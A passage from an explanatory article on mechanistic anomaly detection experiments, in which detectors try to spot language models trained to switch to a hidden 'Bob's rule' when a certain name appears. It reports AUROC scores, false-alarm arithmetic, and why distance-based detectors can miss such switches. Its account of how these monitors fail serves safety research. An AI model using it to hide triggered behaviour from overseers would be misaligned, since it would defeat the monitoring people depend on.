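| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On addition and multiplication, some detectors scored 1.0 or close to it. On sentiment, the average score was close to chance for both models, even though both had learned Bob's behaviour. Johnston and colleagues found that low scores on Llama generally went with weaker quirky behaviour, which would partly explain them. But EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, which called the Llama results "discouraging", noted that the model was still unambiguously quirky on the datasets where detection was hard. These detectors can therefore miss a significant fault in a model.

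The test data explain only some of the poor results. On the science questions, more than 99% of the trusted examples had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the test examples had the answer "false", so even normal test inputs looked very different from the trusted ones. But the answers in the population dataset changed just as sharply, and the detectors still did well on it with Mistral.

Even detectors with the better average AUROCs would raise many false alarms in use. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 has to flag about 57% of normal inputs to catch 95% of anomalies. At 0.99, it has to flag about 5%. Xu hoped for a false-alarm rate of around one in a million, though for inputs from the same source as the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm,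 but that high-stakes use would probably need better detectors and better tests.

### What a distance leaves out

These detectors measure whether a model's internal numbers look unusual, whereas ARC wanted to know whether the usual reason for an output still applies. A detector can therefore flag an output when that reason still applies, or miss one when it no longer does.

An input can be far from the trusted data for reasons unrelated to the output. For example, a new name or a harder question changes the activations even if the model answers in the usual way. A distance measure includes every such change and gives more weight to those that are rarer in the trusted data. With an explanation of the kind ARC wants, changes in activations that the explanation doesn't rely on wouldn't count.

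An important change can also be too small for a distance-based detector to pick up. In an invented example, a detector reads 1,000 independent activations, each with a variance of 1, and a model's switch to Bob's rule raises one of them by 5. Anyone who knew which activation to watch could recognise the switch almost every time. But the squared distance normally averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, and the switch adds only 25 on average, so the detector's AUROC is about 0.65. Similarly, none of the detectors in the experiments did well when the average activations for the two kinds of names were very close together compared with the activations' overall spread.

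A detector that compares distances also relies on the assumption that behaviour resembling past behaviour has the same cause, which ARC wants its estimators to avoid. It doesn't explain why the model's trusted answers were correct. Poor results therefore show that the statistical methods are unreliable and can't yet replace ARC's explanations, but not that a detector based on explanations would fail, since nobody has built one. The good results on arithmetic are equally weak support for ARC's idea, because the detectors may succeed only where training has pushed the activations for the two kinds of names far apart.

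Some detectors did about as well when Bob's rule happened to give the correct answer as when it didn't. For example, the local outlier factor on Llama's activations scored 0.763 when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.768 when they disagreed. ARC would want this from a detector, which should flag an unusual reason even if the output is the same. But the detector might be responding to the kind of name in the prompt, which differs whether or not Alice and Bob agree, rather than to the rule the model used to answer.

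The detectors that estimate effects on the model's answer come closest to ARC's idea, because they measure which parts of the network influence the output. On average they did worse than detectors that used activations alone, and Johnston and colleagues gained nothing by simply combining the two. The two kinds succeeded on somewhat different cases, with a correlation of 0.60 between their scores, compared with 0.97 between the two main scoring rules for activations. In several cases where the activation detectors were no better than chance, those based on effects did modestly better, while the reverse was much less common.
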